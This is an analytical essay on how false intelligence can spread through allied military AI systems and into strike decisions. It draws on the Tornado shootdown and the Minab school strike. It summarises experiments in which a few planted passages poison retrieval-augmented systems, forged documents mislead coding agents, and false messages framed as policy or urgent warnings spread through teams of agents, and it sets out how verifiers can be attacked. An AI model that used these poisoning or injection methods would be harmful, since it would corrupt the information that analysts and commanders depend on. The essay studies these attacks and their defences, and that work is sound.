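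Curveball's reports arrived at about five a month, whereas an AI model can write five versions of one claim in a minute. The versions may share no wording, which makes them harder to recognise as copies. Investigators could eventually confront Curveball about how he knew what he claimed. They can re-examine a chatbot's answer only if somebody has kept the question, the documents it used and the exact version of the model, and even then the model may answer differently the second time.

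### How an AI search brings a false report back

The false report about the launchers does no harm in B's archive until somebody finds it. An older search program looks for matching words and shows the analyst a list of documents. Many AI systems instead use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up passages and a language model writes an answer based on them.

The software divides every document into short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an analyst asks a question, the software converts it the same way and scores each passage by how close its numbers are to the question's. It gives the highest-scoring passages, often five, to the language model, which writes an answer and may cite them.

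Suppose B's archive contains a million passages and only three mention the warehouse. The false report scores 0.91, two routine traffic reports score 0.78 and 0.74, and everything else scores below 0.5. All three reach the model, along with two passages that have little to do with the question. The false report is the only one that mentions launchers, so the model bases its answer on it. Adding another million passages about other subjects would not change the answer, because they would score too low to displace these three.

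Experiments confirm that the size of an archive offers little protection. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five false passages for each question they wanted a system to answer wrongly. Their three collections held between 2.7 million and 8.8 million passages, so the false ones for any question made up less than 0.0002 per cent of a collection. A system using Google's PaLM 2 gave the chosen wrong answer to 97, 99 and 91 per cent of the questions in the three collections. As with the 250 documents in the training experiment by Souly and colleagues, the effect depended on the number of false items rather than their share of the total. The model read only five passages per question, and the false ones could take all five places.

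Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, planted only one false text per question and reported higher success rates than earlier methods.

These tests used short factual questions, public text and passages that the attackers wrote specifically for them. An intelligence archive is harder to get into, and an analyst's questions are usually more complicated. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences. The attacks worked well on the standard collections but much less well on expanded versions of them. But none of the defences gave robust protection, and newer retrieval-augmented systems, including those with AI agents, remained vulnerable.

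The difficulty of breaking into an archive matters less for an alliance, because a compromised member's reports enter its partners' archives through the normal channel, with the correct markings. A false report written in good faith also needs no special wording to be found, because a report about a warehouse scores highly whenever somebody asks about that warehouse. The most exposed subjects are those on which the archive holds few other reports, including the obscure ships and warehouses for which an analyst most needs help.

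The language model is unlikely to detect that the report is weak. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models web pages that disagreed about controversial questions. A page's relevance to the question was the main influence on the models. Features people tend to value, such as scientific references or a neutral tone, made little difference. A model that reads an archive this way would give more weight to a confident report on exactly the right subject than to a cautious one that mentions it in passing.

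B's analyst then uses the answer to write and file an assessment that launchers have moved into the area, and the next search finds both the original report and the assessment. After two more analysts do the same, four of the five passages that reach the model may agree, even though all four come from one phone call. Software that removes duplicates won't help, since each author has used different words. Zou and colleagues tried such a filter, and it did not weaken their attack.

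If A later discovers the mistake and withdraws the original, the three assessments stay in B's archive, and secrecy about who holds copies makes them harder to find.

### Whether the source rules are enough

Intelligence officers could reply that their profession has long known about circular reporting and has rules against it. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 206 requires analysts to cite their sources in finished products and to describe anything that affects the sources' quality. Directive 203 sets standards for the analysis itself. McMahon's (2024) report for Harvard's Belfer Center on whether AI can meet these standards examines two of them, which require analysts to distinguish the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements and to consider alternative explanations.

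NATO staffs also have a traditional grading system. A letter from A to F describes how reliable the source is, and a number from 1 to 6 describes how credible the information is, with 1 meaning that other sources have confirmed it.

This reply is persuasive. An analyst who followed the American rules in the ship case would have compared the chatbot's claim with the reporting on the manifest before sending anything. The rules don't have to mention chatbots to require that check. When officials finally looked more closely, they found the mistake in time. The senators who asked for an investigation similarly argue in their letter that "strong tradecraft standards" should keep AI-generated errors out of every intelligence report an agency distributes.

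But it isn't known whether the rules failed in that case or the analyst ignored them. TechRadar notes that there is no information about which checks took place before the report reached the people preparing the operation. Several US officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, and that there is no single standard for verifying the tools' output. Some also said that AI is putting analysts under pressure to work faster, which leaves less time for the verification that would have caught the mistake.

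A report can also follow the citation rule and be wrong. Suppose the analyst had listed the manifest reporting and the intercepts as sources. Both were genuine, and the format would have been correct. The error was in the inference drawn from them, and a list of sources doesn't show who or what made that inference. Readers normally assume that a trained person did. If the report named the model and attached its answer, readers would at least know where to look for the error.

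The grading system has a similar gap when one country shares a report with another. B's officers would grade the launcher report on A's record as a partner. If that record is good, they might grade it B2, meaning "usually reliable" and "probably true". The letter rates A's intelligence service, because that is the only source B can see, and does not assess the model that wrote the text. When other allies send back assessments based on the report, an officer who follows the rules may raise the number to 1.

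## Chains of AI agents that pass on each other's conclusions

An officer who raises a report's grade because several allies agree has at least read the report, but armies could also hand this step to AI systems. One would read a member's reports and write a conclusion, a second would merge the conclusions of several members, and a third would draft a recommendation from the merged text. The second and third would work from what the previous system wrote, often without the evidence behind it. None of the public accounts of EFDI discussed above describes such a chain, so the evidence on its dangers comes from laboratory experiments, mainly four preprints from 2026.

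### From one agent to a chain

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching files, running programs and sending messages. It chooses each step according to the result of the last one. A chatbot asked "What is in the warehouse?" writes an answer, while an agent may first search an archive, open four reports and look up a ship. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that a small fault can make the whole task fail when an agent works in many steps and its memory carries over from one to the next. The survey describes research on the risks between interacting agents as largely exploratory, while defences for single models are well established.

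Agents are easy to connect because they both read and produce text. Software inserts the first agent's answer into the text that the second agent reads. If the first agent concludes from a phone call that "Six launchers are at the warehouse", the second agent gets that sentence but not the call itself, unless somebody designed the software to include it. Developers split work this way because a long task can be too much for one agent, and because a cheaper model can do the routine reading.

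The roles in these chains correspond roughly to parts of an alliance. A worker reads the evidence and reports on it, like a member's own system. An aggregator merges the workers' reports, like a fusion cell (the headquarters team or software that combines reporting from several members). An orchestrator assigns tasks and uses the answers, like a headquarters that asks a member to search its archive. In a laboratory, one operator owns all the agents and can let the aggregator open any file, but a fusion cell often has no right to see a member's evidence.

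### A simple model of how an error spreads

Suppose an agent has adopted a false claim and repeats it in its output. The number of further agents it misleads is, on average:

new misled agents = number of readers × share of readers who adopt the claim

If four agents read a misled agent's output and each has a 30 per cent chance of adopting the false claim, that agent misleads an average of 1.2 others (4 × 0.3). Ten misled agents then mislead 12 more, those 12 mislead about 14, and the error spreads. A check that halves the chance of adoption to 15 per cent lowers the average to 0.6. Ten misled agents then mislead six, those six mislead three or four, and the error dies out. Epidemiologists calculate the same average for diseases and call it the reproduction number. Starting from one agent, an error with a reproduction number of 1.2 reaches about 32 agents within ten steps. At 0.6, it reaches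 an average of 2.5 agents before it disappears.

The calculation assumes that every agent has four readers who have not seen the claim before, but a small team soon runs out of such readers. The calculation also treats the readers' decisions as independent. If all four run on the same language model, they may all adopt the claim or all reject it, which leaves the average at 1.2 but makes a single outcome much harder to predict. Finally, the calculation gives each reader only one chance to adopt the claim. A reader who sees it in the outputs of two misled agents has a 51 per cent chance of adopting it (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), even if both agents got it from the same source, which is another case of double counting.

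The simple version also assumes that a misled agent repeats the claim once and then drops it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, use a model without this assumption. For a network in which every agent has the same number of readers, its early growth is:

growth per round = (1 − δ) + β × number of readers

Here β is the chance that a reader adopts the claim in one round, and δ is the chance that a misled agent drops it. The simple calculation is the case where δ is 1. If only half of the misled agents drop the claim after each round, the error grows again despite the check in the example, because (1 − 0.5) + 0.6 = 1.1, which is more than 1. A check therefore has to make readers less likely to adopt a false claim and also make misled agents drop it.

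Xie and colleagues fitted their model to tests in which five agents exchanged messages for five rounds and one of them started with a meaningless codeword. When all the agents could read each other's messages, the best fit gave an agent a 37 per cent chance of adopting the codeword and a 2.5 per cent chance of dropping it. By the end, 98 per cent of the agents were repeating it. These rates may not apply to a claim about a drone, because an agent has no reason to doubt a meaningless codeword. But when the researchers fitted the model to runs with false claims, the chance of dropping the claim was also low, at 2 per cent or less in all six systems they tested.

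A growth rate is also a poor guide to whether an error will reach the end of a short chain. If each agent has only one reader, it can mislead at most one other, so the reproduction number cannot exceed 1. But an error with an 80 per cent chance of passing each handover has a 51 per cent chance of surviving three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A commander at the end of that chain may therefore receive the error, even though it would probably have died out after ten more handovers.

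### What an aggregator does with a misled worker's report

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested such a chain. They wrote 180 short fictional passages, each with a question that had two possible answers, such as which of two people designed an agreement. Both names appeared in the passage. Because the facts were invented, a language model could not answer from memory. An attacking agent tried to persuade a worker agent that the wrong answer was correct. The worker then reported its conclusion to an aggregator, which saw neither the attack nor the passage.

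The researchers used five aggregators: Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google. Each answered 150 or 180 questions, for a total of 780. With honest workers, the aggregators made no mistakes. Under attack, the workers were wrong in 757 cases, and the aggregators repeated the error in 751 of them. When the researchers also gave the aggregators the original passage, they made no mistakes, although the workers were still as misled as before.

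The first of these results follows almost directly from the experiment's design. An aggregator with one report and no other information has little choice but to repeat it, so 751 out of 757 shows that a better model is no protection if it never sees the evidence, not that the five models were gullible. A fusion cell that gets only conclusions from its members is in the same position. However, the chain in the experiment had only one worker, while a fusion cell would usually have reports from several members, and an honest report that contradicted the false one might raise doubts.

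How a claim is presented also affects whether a model accepts it. Wang and Mannby compared how 18 models reacted to a forged document and to another agent's unsupported assertion. Claude Sonnet 5 switched to the wrong answer in every case with the document and in none with the assertion. GPT-5.5 switched in 99 per cent of cases with the document and 1 per cent with the assertion. Several older models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, switched more often with the assertion. Overall, the models that best resisted the assertion tended to accept the forged document most readily. This matters for an alliance because allies send each other formatted reports, and the report about the Chinese ship had also gained credibility from its format.

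### When a weaker agent does the reading

In a more realistic test, Wang and Mannby used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, commercial products that write computer code, search files and can pass work to helper agents. The researchers placed forged records in a collection of files that also contained the genuine record. Most of the forgeries could be recognized because they had an earlier date than the record they claimed to correct and lacked an archive number. A strong agent either searched the files itself or had to rely on a weaker helper's report.

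The table gives the number of wrong answers to 180 questions. A dash marks a test that the researchers did not run.

| Product and forgery | Strong agent reads the files | Weaker agent works alone | Strong agent relies on weaker agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 |
| Codex, five forged documents | 99 | – | 122 |
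| Claude Code, correction without telltale signs | 175 | – | 173 |
| Codex, correction without telltale signs | 180 | – | 180 |

With the archivist's note, the combined system did almost as badly as the weaker agent working alone. The handover itself was not the main cause. When the helper was as strong as the orchestrator, Claude Code made no errors in 180 questions with either the note or the five documents, and Codex made one error with the note. In an alliance, a member that can only afford a cheaper model might limit the accuracy of every partner that relies on its summaries.

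Part of the explanation may be that the helper's report left out the warning signs. In the test with five forged documents, Claude Code's strong agent pointed out the missing archive number every time it opened the files, but the weaker agent's report mentioned it in only 96 of 180 cases. The orchestrator gave the wrong answer in 21 of those 96 cases (22 per cent), compared with 54 of the other 84 (64 per cent). With the archivist's note, the rates were 7 and 13 per cent, a difference too small to rule out chance. Passing on the warning probably helps, but it doesn't replace seeing the record.

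### One false message in a small team

Members of an alliance also read each other's output, so an alliance is more than a single chain. Xie and colleagues tested this with six software frameworks for building teams of agents. In two frameworks, the agents work in a fixed order; in two, a central agent assigns the work; and in two, all agents read a shared conversation. The teams had three or four members, with roles such as planner, programmer and reviewer.

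The researchers inserted one false message into each team's work and checked whether its claim appeared in the final product. They used 20 tasks in each of three areas (data analysis, mathematics and school science) and ran each task three times, so every combination of framework, area and message type had 60 runs.

When the message simply stated the false claim, the claim reached the final product in less than 12 per cent of runs in nearly every combination, though one framework repeated it in 47 per cent of the mathematics runs. When the message presented the same kind of claim as company policy or an urgent security warning, it reached the final product in 77 to 100 per cent of runs in five of the frameworks, and in 32 to 52 per cent in the sixth, CrewAI. LangGraph uses a central agent just as CrewAI does, but its rate was at least 98 per cent, so the details of the software matter as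 well as the pattern of connections.

How far an error spreads can also depend heavily on where it starts. In a separate test, the researchers planted an outdated notice in one agent's standing instructions, a fault closer to an honest mistake than to an attack. When the central agent had the notice, the error spread to the whole team in both LangGraph and CrewAI. When an ordinary member had it, the spread was only 10 per cent in LangGraph and 16 per cent in CrewAI. A fusion cell could therefore be both the most dangerous place for a fault and the best place to stop one.

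This seems to contradict Wang and Mannby, whose aggregators stopped almost nothing. A likely reason is that the central agents in Xie and colleagues' teams could also compare the error with the task itself and the other members' work. But when the researchers planted the notice in the first agent of a chain or in a central agent, every agent in five of the six frameworks had adopted it by the end, even though the teams included agents whose job was to review the work.

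*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) estimated reproduction numbers for teams of six agents. The teams ran on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max and discussed 1,317 factual questions for five rounds. For each agent, the paper adds up the chances that each of the others will adopt its claim, then averages these totals over the team. This method is close to the simple spread model. Under attack and without a defence, the reproduction number was 0.86 in a ring, 1.13 when all agents were connected and 1.21 in a network with a few highly connected agents. In the fully connected team every agent had five readers, so 1.13 means that each reader had, on average, about a 23 per cent chance of adopting a claim.

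Those figures would put the ring just below the dividing line and the other two networks above it. The paper also reports that the reproduction number rose from 0.89 with three agents to 1.31 with 12. But some of its results are inconsistent. One table gives the rate of false claims without an attack as 1.8 per cent, and another gives 0.6 per cent. The totals imply 24 agent outputs per question, but six agents over five rounds would produce 30 in a single run, and the paper describes 100 runs of each configuration. More connections plausibly help an error spread, but the exact reproduction numbers deserve little weight.

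### Misled agents after the attacker is gone

If misled agents seldom drop a claim, removing the source of the claim will not stop it from spreading. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between agents that an attacker controls and agents that gave correct answers until the attacker's messages misled them. Most earlier defences were designed to detect only the attacker. The researchers let attackers act for one round, then compared three responses: doing nothing, dealing with the attackers, and dealing with both the attackers and the misled agents.

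According to the paper, leaving the misled agents alone raised the attack's success in the third round by 11 per cent for attacks through the agents' memory and by 30 per cent for attacks through their tools. But in the paper's results for GPT-4o-mini without any defence, success rises by exactly the same amounts between the first and third rounds, from 27.3 to 38.3 per cent and from 37.5 to 67.5 per cent. The match may be a coincidence, or the text may describe the wrong comparison. The paper also reports smaller increases of 7 and 5 per cent between those rounds, apparently for the case where the defence dealt only with the attackers. Either way, the error continued to spread, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

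A comparison of complete defences also suggests that rewriting misled agents' messages helps. In the memory attack on GPT-4o-mini agents, 38.3 per cent of agents gave wrong answers in the third round without a defence. An earlier method that cuts off suspected attackers reduced this to 18.0 per cent. INFA-Guard, which replaces attackers and also rewrites the misled agents' messages, reduced it to 6.1 per cent. INFA-Guard also detects attackers differently, so the whole improvement cannot be attributed to the rewriting.

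The subject of the question also mattered. Without a defence, the share of GPT-4o-mini agents with wrong answers rose over three rounds from 36 to 59 per cent on common-sense questions and from 7 to 18 per cent on arithmetic problems. False results may have been less persuasive in arithmetic because an agent can redo a calculation, but it has no comparable way to test a partner's statement about what is in a warehouse.

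If country A produces a false report and B and C adopt it, the agents in B and C can keep repeating the claim to each other even after the alliance disconnects A. The alliance therefore also has to clean up the systems that have already used the report.

### How well source checks worked

The strongest evidence for source checks is that errors fell to zero when Wang and Mannby gave their aggregators the original passage. But the passage in those tests was short, genuine and clear, so an aggregator that read it would almost certainly find the answer.

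In the last two rows of the table, where the forgery has no visible flaws, the strong agents gave the wrong answer in 175 of 180 cases and in all 180 cases, even though they read the files themselves. The paper's abstract highlights that strong agents made almost no errors in more than 1,000 direct trials, but this total leaves out the forgeries they failed to catch. Checking a summary against its source can reveal that the summary has changed the evidence, but readers can detect changes to the evidence itself only if they have something else to compare it with.

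In another test with a commercial product, a simple warning worked about as well as a source check. Without protection, the agent gave 15 wrong answers in 40 runs. That number fell to three when the helper had to quote the original record, and to one when the instructions included only a warning that the files might be unreliable. With 40 runs each, the difference between three and one could easily be due to chance. A warning is easy to add, but if an alliance attaches one to every partner's report, its agents may begin to reject true reports too.

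Xie and colleagues tried a more elaborate check. Software between the agents splits each message into single statements and compares them with statements it has already confirmed. It returns any contradiction to the sender for correction and, depending on the setting, looks up statements it can't confirm. On average, the fastest setting kept the false claim out of the final product in 89 per cent of runs, and the strictest in 94 per cent. When agents only reviewed their own messages, the figure was 32 per cent. The fastest setting did much worse in some cases, succeeding in only 58 per cent of runs against one type of message in LangGraph.

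Blocking false claims was essential. When the researchers let the software detect them but not stop or return them, only 3 per cent of final products were free of the error, compared with 2 per cent without any check. Another defence, which blocked too much, kept the error out of 79 per cent of final products but interrupted the work so often that only 11 per cent of its runs gave a result that was both clean and usable.

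The fastest setting took about 150 seconds to produce each clean and usable result, and the strictest about 218, compared with 92 for self-review. An intelligence report can usually wait an extra minute or two, but in air defence the delay could be too long. The strictest setting added about two minutes, roughly the time Ukraine's Delta system reportedly needs to go from detection to engagement.

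How well a check works also depends on how accurate the verifier is. In Jamshidi's experiment, the full defence reduced the rate of false claims from 11.8 to 7.2 per cent. When the verifier got 30 per cent of its decisions wrong, the rate rose to 11.9 per cent, about the same as with no defence. Attacking the verifier did more damage than attacking one or two ordinary agents. The paper's inconsistencies affect these results too, but the general point is sound.

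### What applies to military networks

The percentages probably don't apply to intelligence work. The agents answered quiz questions, solved textbook problems or searched invented archives, and the researchers always knew the right answer. An intelligence question may have no clear answer in any file. Even a genuine intercept can be ambiguous, as with the clerk who had only heard a rumour about launchers. In such a case, supplying the source would give the aggregator a reason for doubt but would not guarantee a correct conclusion.

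Most of the teams had no more than six agents. Zhou and colleagues also tried teams of 20 and 50, in which the error grew more slowly. Without a defence, the share of agents with wrong answers rose over three rounds from 15 to 21 per cent with 20 agents, and from 13 to 17 per cent with 50. Three rounds are too few to show where the growth would have stopped. An alliance's systems would exchange reports for months, and new systems would join with no record of which old claims had already failed a check.

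None of the experiments put human analysts between the agents. Analysts could stop many errors, because they know the region, remember earlier reports and can telephone a colleague. In the spread model, analysts who caught half of the false claims would reduce the 1.2 to 0.6. But analysts can also make matters worse. In the case of the Chinese ship, one analyst passed the error on and other officials caught it, and a single case can't show which reaction is more common.

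An aggregator cannot correct a conclusion without some evidence against it, and this is the finding most likely to apply to an alliance. It follows from what the aggregator receives and does not depend on the quiz questions or on a particular model. Better models may notice more forgeries when they read a source, but they cannot examine a source that a partner has withheld. No one yet knows how often the resulting errors would get past human staff. An alliance could measure this in an exercise by planting a harmless false report in one member's system and counting how many partners repeat it, with the source attached in half of the trials.

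## From a false entry to a strike

A false report can sit in a partner's archive for months without hurting anyone. It becomes dangerous when an officer uses it to propose a target. Armed forces then put the proposal through a series of checks and decisions, called targeting, before anyone fires. In an alliance, several countries may share this work, and each may assume that another has looked at the evidence.

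### Six steps and three countries

In the earlier warehouse example, country A reported six missile launchers based on a clerk's rumour and a photograph of six crates. The table follows that entry through an invented allied operation.

| Step | What happens | Who might do it | What could expose the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A system reports launchers in the warehouse | A | A second look at the intercept |
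| Nomination | An officer proposes the warehouse as a target and records its location and use | B | Asking A what its report is based on |
| Validation | Analysts check that the target is military and the information current | Allied headquarters | New images, or a source that doesn't depend on A |
| Legal and command approval | A lawyer assesses the attack and a commander authorises it | Allied headquarters | A question about the evidence behind the file |
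| Assignment to a weapon | Staff or software choose a unit within range | Allied headquarters and C | An objection from C's representative |
| Strike | A crew fires at the coordinates | C | Very little, unless the crew can see the building |

The American targeting cycle also has six phases, but it starts with the commander's objectives and ends with an assessment of the damage, as Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains. In the second phase, target development, officers confirm that a target is lawful. Under American doctrine, they should review all the available intelligence at that point and not simply accept a label from a database.

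Most later steps rely on the entry being true. The lawyer asks whether an attack on a launcher store would harm too many civilians nearby, and the weapons planner asks which missile would destroy it. Both can do their jobs well, and the missile can still hit a warehouse full of machine parts. Just Security makes the same point about American military lawyers, whose review will not reveal that data is outdated if it starts from that data.

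Allies are already practising this division of labour. At the exercise Dynamic Front 26, they worked on passing data from one country's sensors to another's weapons without delay, according to Military Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1,500 targets daily* (2026). The eastern-flank plan goes further. General Donahue told Defense News that he wanted a common launcher that could fire any country's munitions and a fire-control system that any nation could use. The shared data layer would connect them.

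A country that lends forces to a coalition normally keeps the right to hold them back. Its representative at the joint headquarters, often called a red card holder, can refuse to let its aircraft, launchers or bases take part in a particular attack. In the example, C's representative could refuse when the headquarters assigns C's battery to strike the warehouse, or during approval if C takes part in it.

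This refusal covers only C's own forces. The headquarters can assign the warehouse to another country's battery, and the entry stays on the list unless the representative can explain what is wrong with it. That is difficult because the representative has the target file but not the intercept. Country A, which has the intercept, may have no representative in the process once it has shared its report.

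### Reviewing 1,500 targets a day

At the December 2026 conference in Wiesbaden, Brigadier General Steven Carpenter said that "we have to do 1,500 targets a day". Stars and Stripes reported the remark, and DeCamp (2026) quotes it along with Carpenter's view that a convention centre full of analysts could not keep up. Major General Norrie told the same conference that AI had cut parts of the targeting cycle from "days and weeks" to minutes.

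In February, Carpenter told reporters that his forces must "develop, maintain custody, and pass" at least 1,500 targets every 24 hours, Military Times reports. Maintaining custody means keeping track of a target. The figure doesn't necessarily mean 1,500 strikes. He presented it as a way to dominate an enemy, not just to match one.

It is still far above recent experience. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day, according to a White House count cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). *Army Speeds AI Warfighting Push as US Troops are in Active Combat* (2026) describes a Colorado exercise in which an American division with AI tools dealt with 15 targets in one hour. Even if the division kept up that pace day and night, it would reach only 360 a day.

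Suppose a headquarters has 50 reviewers who each work one 12-hour shift a day. Together they have 600 hours a day, or 24 minutes for each of 1,500 targets. They would have less time per target if they took breaks or if more than one person checked each target. If 2 per cent of the entries are false, 30 false targets arrive every day. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of them, they remove 27 and let three through, or 21 a week.

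The 2 per cent is an assumption, and the real share could be much higher. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which the Maven system identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. Maven's figures are for an older version of the software labelling single objects, not for a target list that analysts have already worked on.

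Reviewers also reject correct entries. If they reject 5 per cent of the 1,470 genuine targets, they remove about 74 of them each day along with the 27 false ones. Commanders would see that nearly three-quarters of the rejections were mistakes and might press for a looser review.

Carpenter proposes using AI to free analysts for the hardest cases, while a human keeps the final decision. UNIAN's *Армія США готується до "найгіршого дня в Україні"*, a Ukrainian summary of a Business Insider article, reports that he does not want to replace the analysts. If 1,200 easy targets take five minutes each, reviewers have 100 minutes for each of the remaining 300. But somebody has to decide which targets are easy, and a building that has been on a military list for years will probably look easy.

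The 90 per cent catch rate depends on reviewers having some evidence that an entry is false. Suppose that 20 of the 30 false entries come from one corrupted database, and that reviewers check them against the same database. The entries match it, so the reviewers catch perhaps one in ten of them. They miss 18 of those 20 entries and one of the other ten. Nineteen false targets get through each day instead of three, and the overall catch rate falls to 37 per cent.

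Adding reviewers helps only if they have different evidence. In the original example, a second review that independently caught 90 per cent of the remaining errors would reduce three missed targets a day to about two a week. If the second team also consults the corrupted database, it will miss most of the same 18 errors.

American planners ran into this problem in 1999, when one of their bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. The Central Intelligence Agency had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Thomas Pickering, the American diplomat who explained the error to Beijing, said the review process was circular because reviewers had compared the target with a database entry based on the same faulty work.

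Shorter deadlines make people less likely to look for other evidence. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, warns in Klare's article that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, could make approval "a mere formality." Experienced reviewers may also be scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said targeting had declined as a career field over two decades and that in 2017 he could hardly find people to fill the posts, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

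### NATO's aim of halving the delay

NATO has its own programme to speed up this process, called Next Generation Targeting. It would combine national data with AI and data-management tools that members can add separately. One stated aim is to cut the time between information and decision by more than 50 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting*. NATO says humans would keep authority over engagement decisions and AI would sift sensor data and suggest options.

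NATO tested this and related technology at FUSE, an event in Latvia, with more than 30 countries and 100 companies. NATO describes the work as experimentation, and it is not yet known whether deployable systems will follow on schedule.

The effect on review depends on where the time savings come from. Suppose a target takes 60 minutes from detection to decision. Computers and staff spend 36 of those minutes moving and sorting data, and a reviewer spends the other 24 checking it. If AI cuts the 36 minutes to six, the alliance halves the total to 30 minutes and the reviewer keeps all 24. If AI saves only 18 minutes, the reviewer has to give up 12 to reach the same total.

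NATO's promise of human authority doesn't ensure that errors will be caught. An officer with 30 seconds and a summary has the same formal authority as one with an hour and the original photographs, but is much less likely to find a mistake. The promise would be easier to judge if it included a minimum review time or a right to see the evidence.

### The Tornado shot down by an ally

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base. Both crew members died. The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found faults on both the American and British sides.

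Patriot's software classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria were broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the threat from Iraq.

The battery also sent the aircraft an electronic request for identification and received no reply. The board thought the most likely reason was a power failure in the Tornado's identification equipment, and the crew probably had no warning of the failure. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode.

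The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. It had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had little practice in recognising false alarms. According to the board, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. Deciding quickly therefore made a mistake more likely, but waiting would have been dangerous if the object had been a real missile.

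The error arose in the battery that fired, so the case doesn't show how false data passes from one ally to another. It also involved fixed classification rules rather than a trained AI model, and the battery fired in self-defence, with no time for a legal review.

The case is also a good argument for sharing data. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach its headquarters only through another battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. An alliance that restricts data to stop errors from spreading may cause accidents like this one.

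### The school in Minab

The American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, hit a fixed building that analysts had years to examine. Missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an interview about a Drop Site News investigation, gives at least 156 dead, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States responsible.

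The school building had once been part of a naval base belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) reports that a fence separated it from the base by 2016, and that satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found an outdoor play area in Google Earth images from as early as 2017. But the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war. Officers there reportedly used the data to prepare coordinates without checking that it was current.

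The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. American doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

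Other warnings did reach the people preparing targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's finding that the targeting software contained alerts to recheck old intelligence. Cohen's sources say senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" because they were in a hurry to supply targets at the start of the war. Linking the databases would have delivered the analyst's note, but a commander could still have ignored it.

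Reporters disagree about the role of AI. In March, former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts, Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the error, since a closer look at the satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Officials also told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause.

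By autumn the reporting had changed. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* said a Bloomberg investigation had found that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI. This later account deserves somewhat more weight because the investigators had done more work by then. However, the Pentagon had not published the investigators' report by mid-October, so outsiders can't check what "over-reliance" means.

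Both accounts could be true, since people created the wrong label long before the war and AI could still have helped it reach the strike list. The Decoder reports that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model built in, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Just Security raises the possibility that such a system passed on the old label with "a false aura of analytical confidence". Nobody has publicly confirmed that this happened.

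No account mentions a saboteur or an ally that supplied the label. But the handover between two American organisations resembles one between allies, because Central Command used a classification somebody else had made. In July, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target. An alliance would also need a procedure for an analyst in one country to warn the country that keeps the list.

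### Legal responsibility for using an ally's data

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main duty to verify targets. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the treaty, but according to Just Security, this duty is customary law, which binds the country anyway.

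Lawyers disagree about whether an officer who takes care but mistakes a civilian site for a military one has broken the law. On an objective reading, the target must actually be military, so an attack on a school is unlawful whatever the attacker believed. Under the American reading, a reasonable belief held in good faith that the target is military is enough. Just Security treats failure to verify a target as a separate breach. It finds the Minab strike hard to reconcile with the duty to verify, because planners relied on years-old data even though public images showed that the site had changed.

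Article 57 makes no exception for information from an ally, but it doesn't require the receiver to repeat the ally's investigation. A strict reader could argue that B can almost always ask A for the basis of its report, and must treat the warehouse as unverified if A refuses to answer. A more lenient reader could reply that intelligence services have good reasons to hide their sources, and that what is "feasible" depends on the time available. The lenient view is convincing when a crew has one minute to stop a missile, but much weaker when B could photograph the warehouse again tomorrow.

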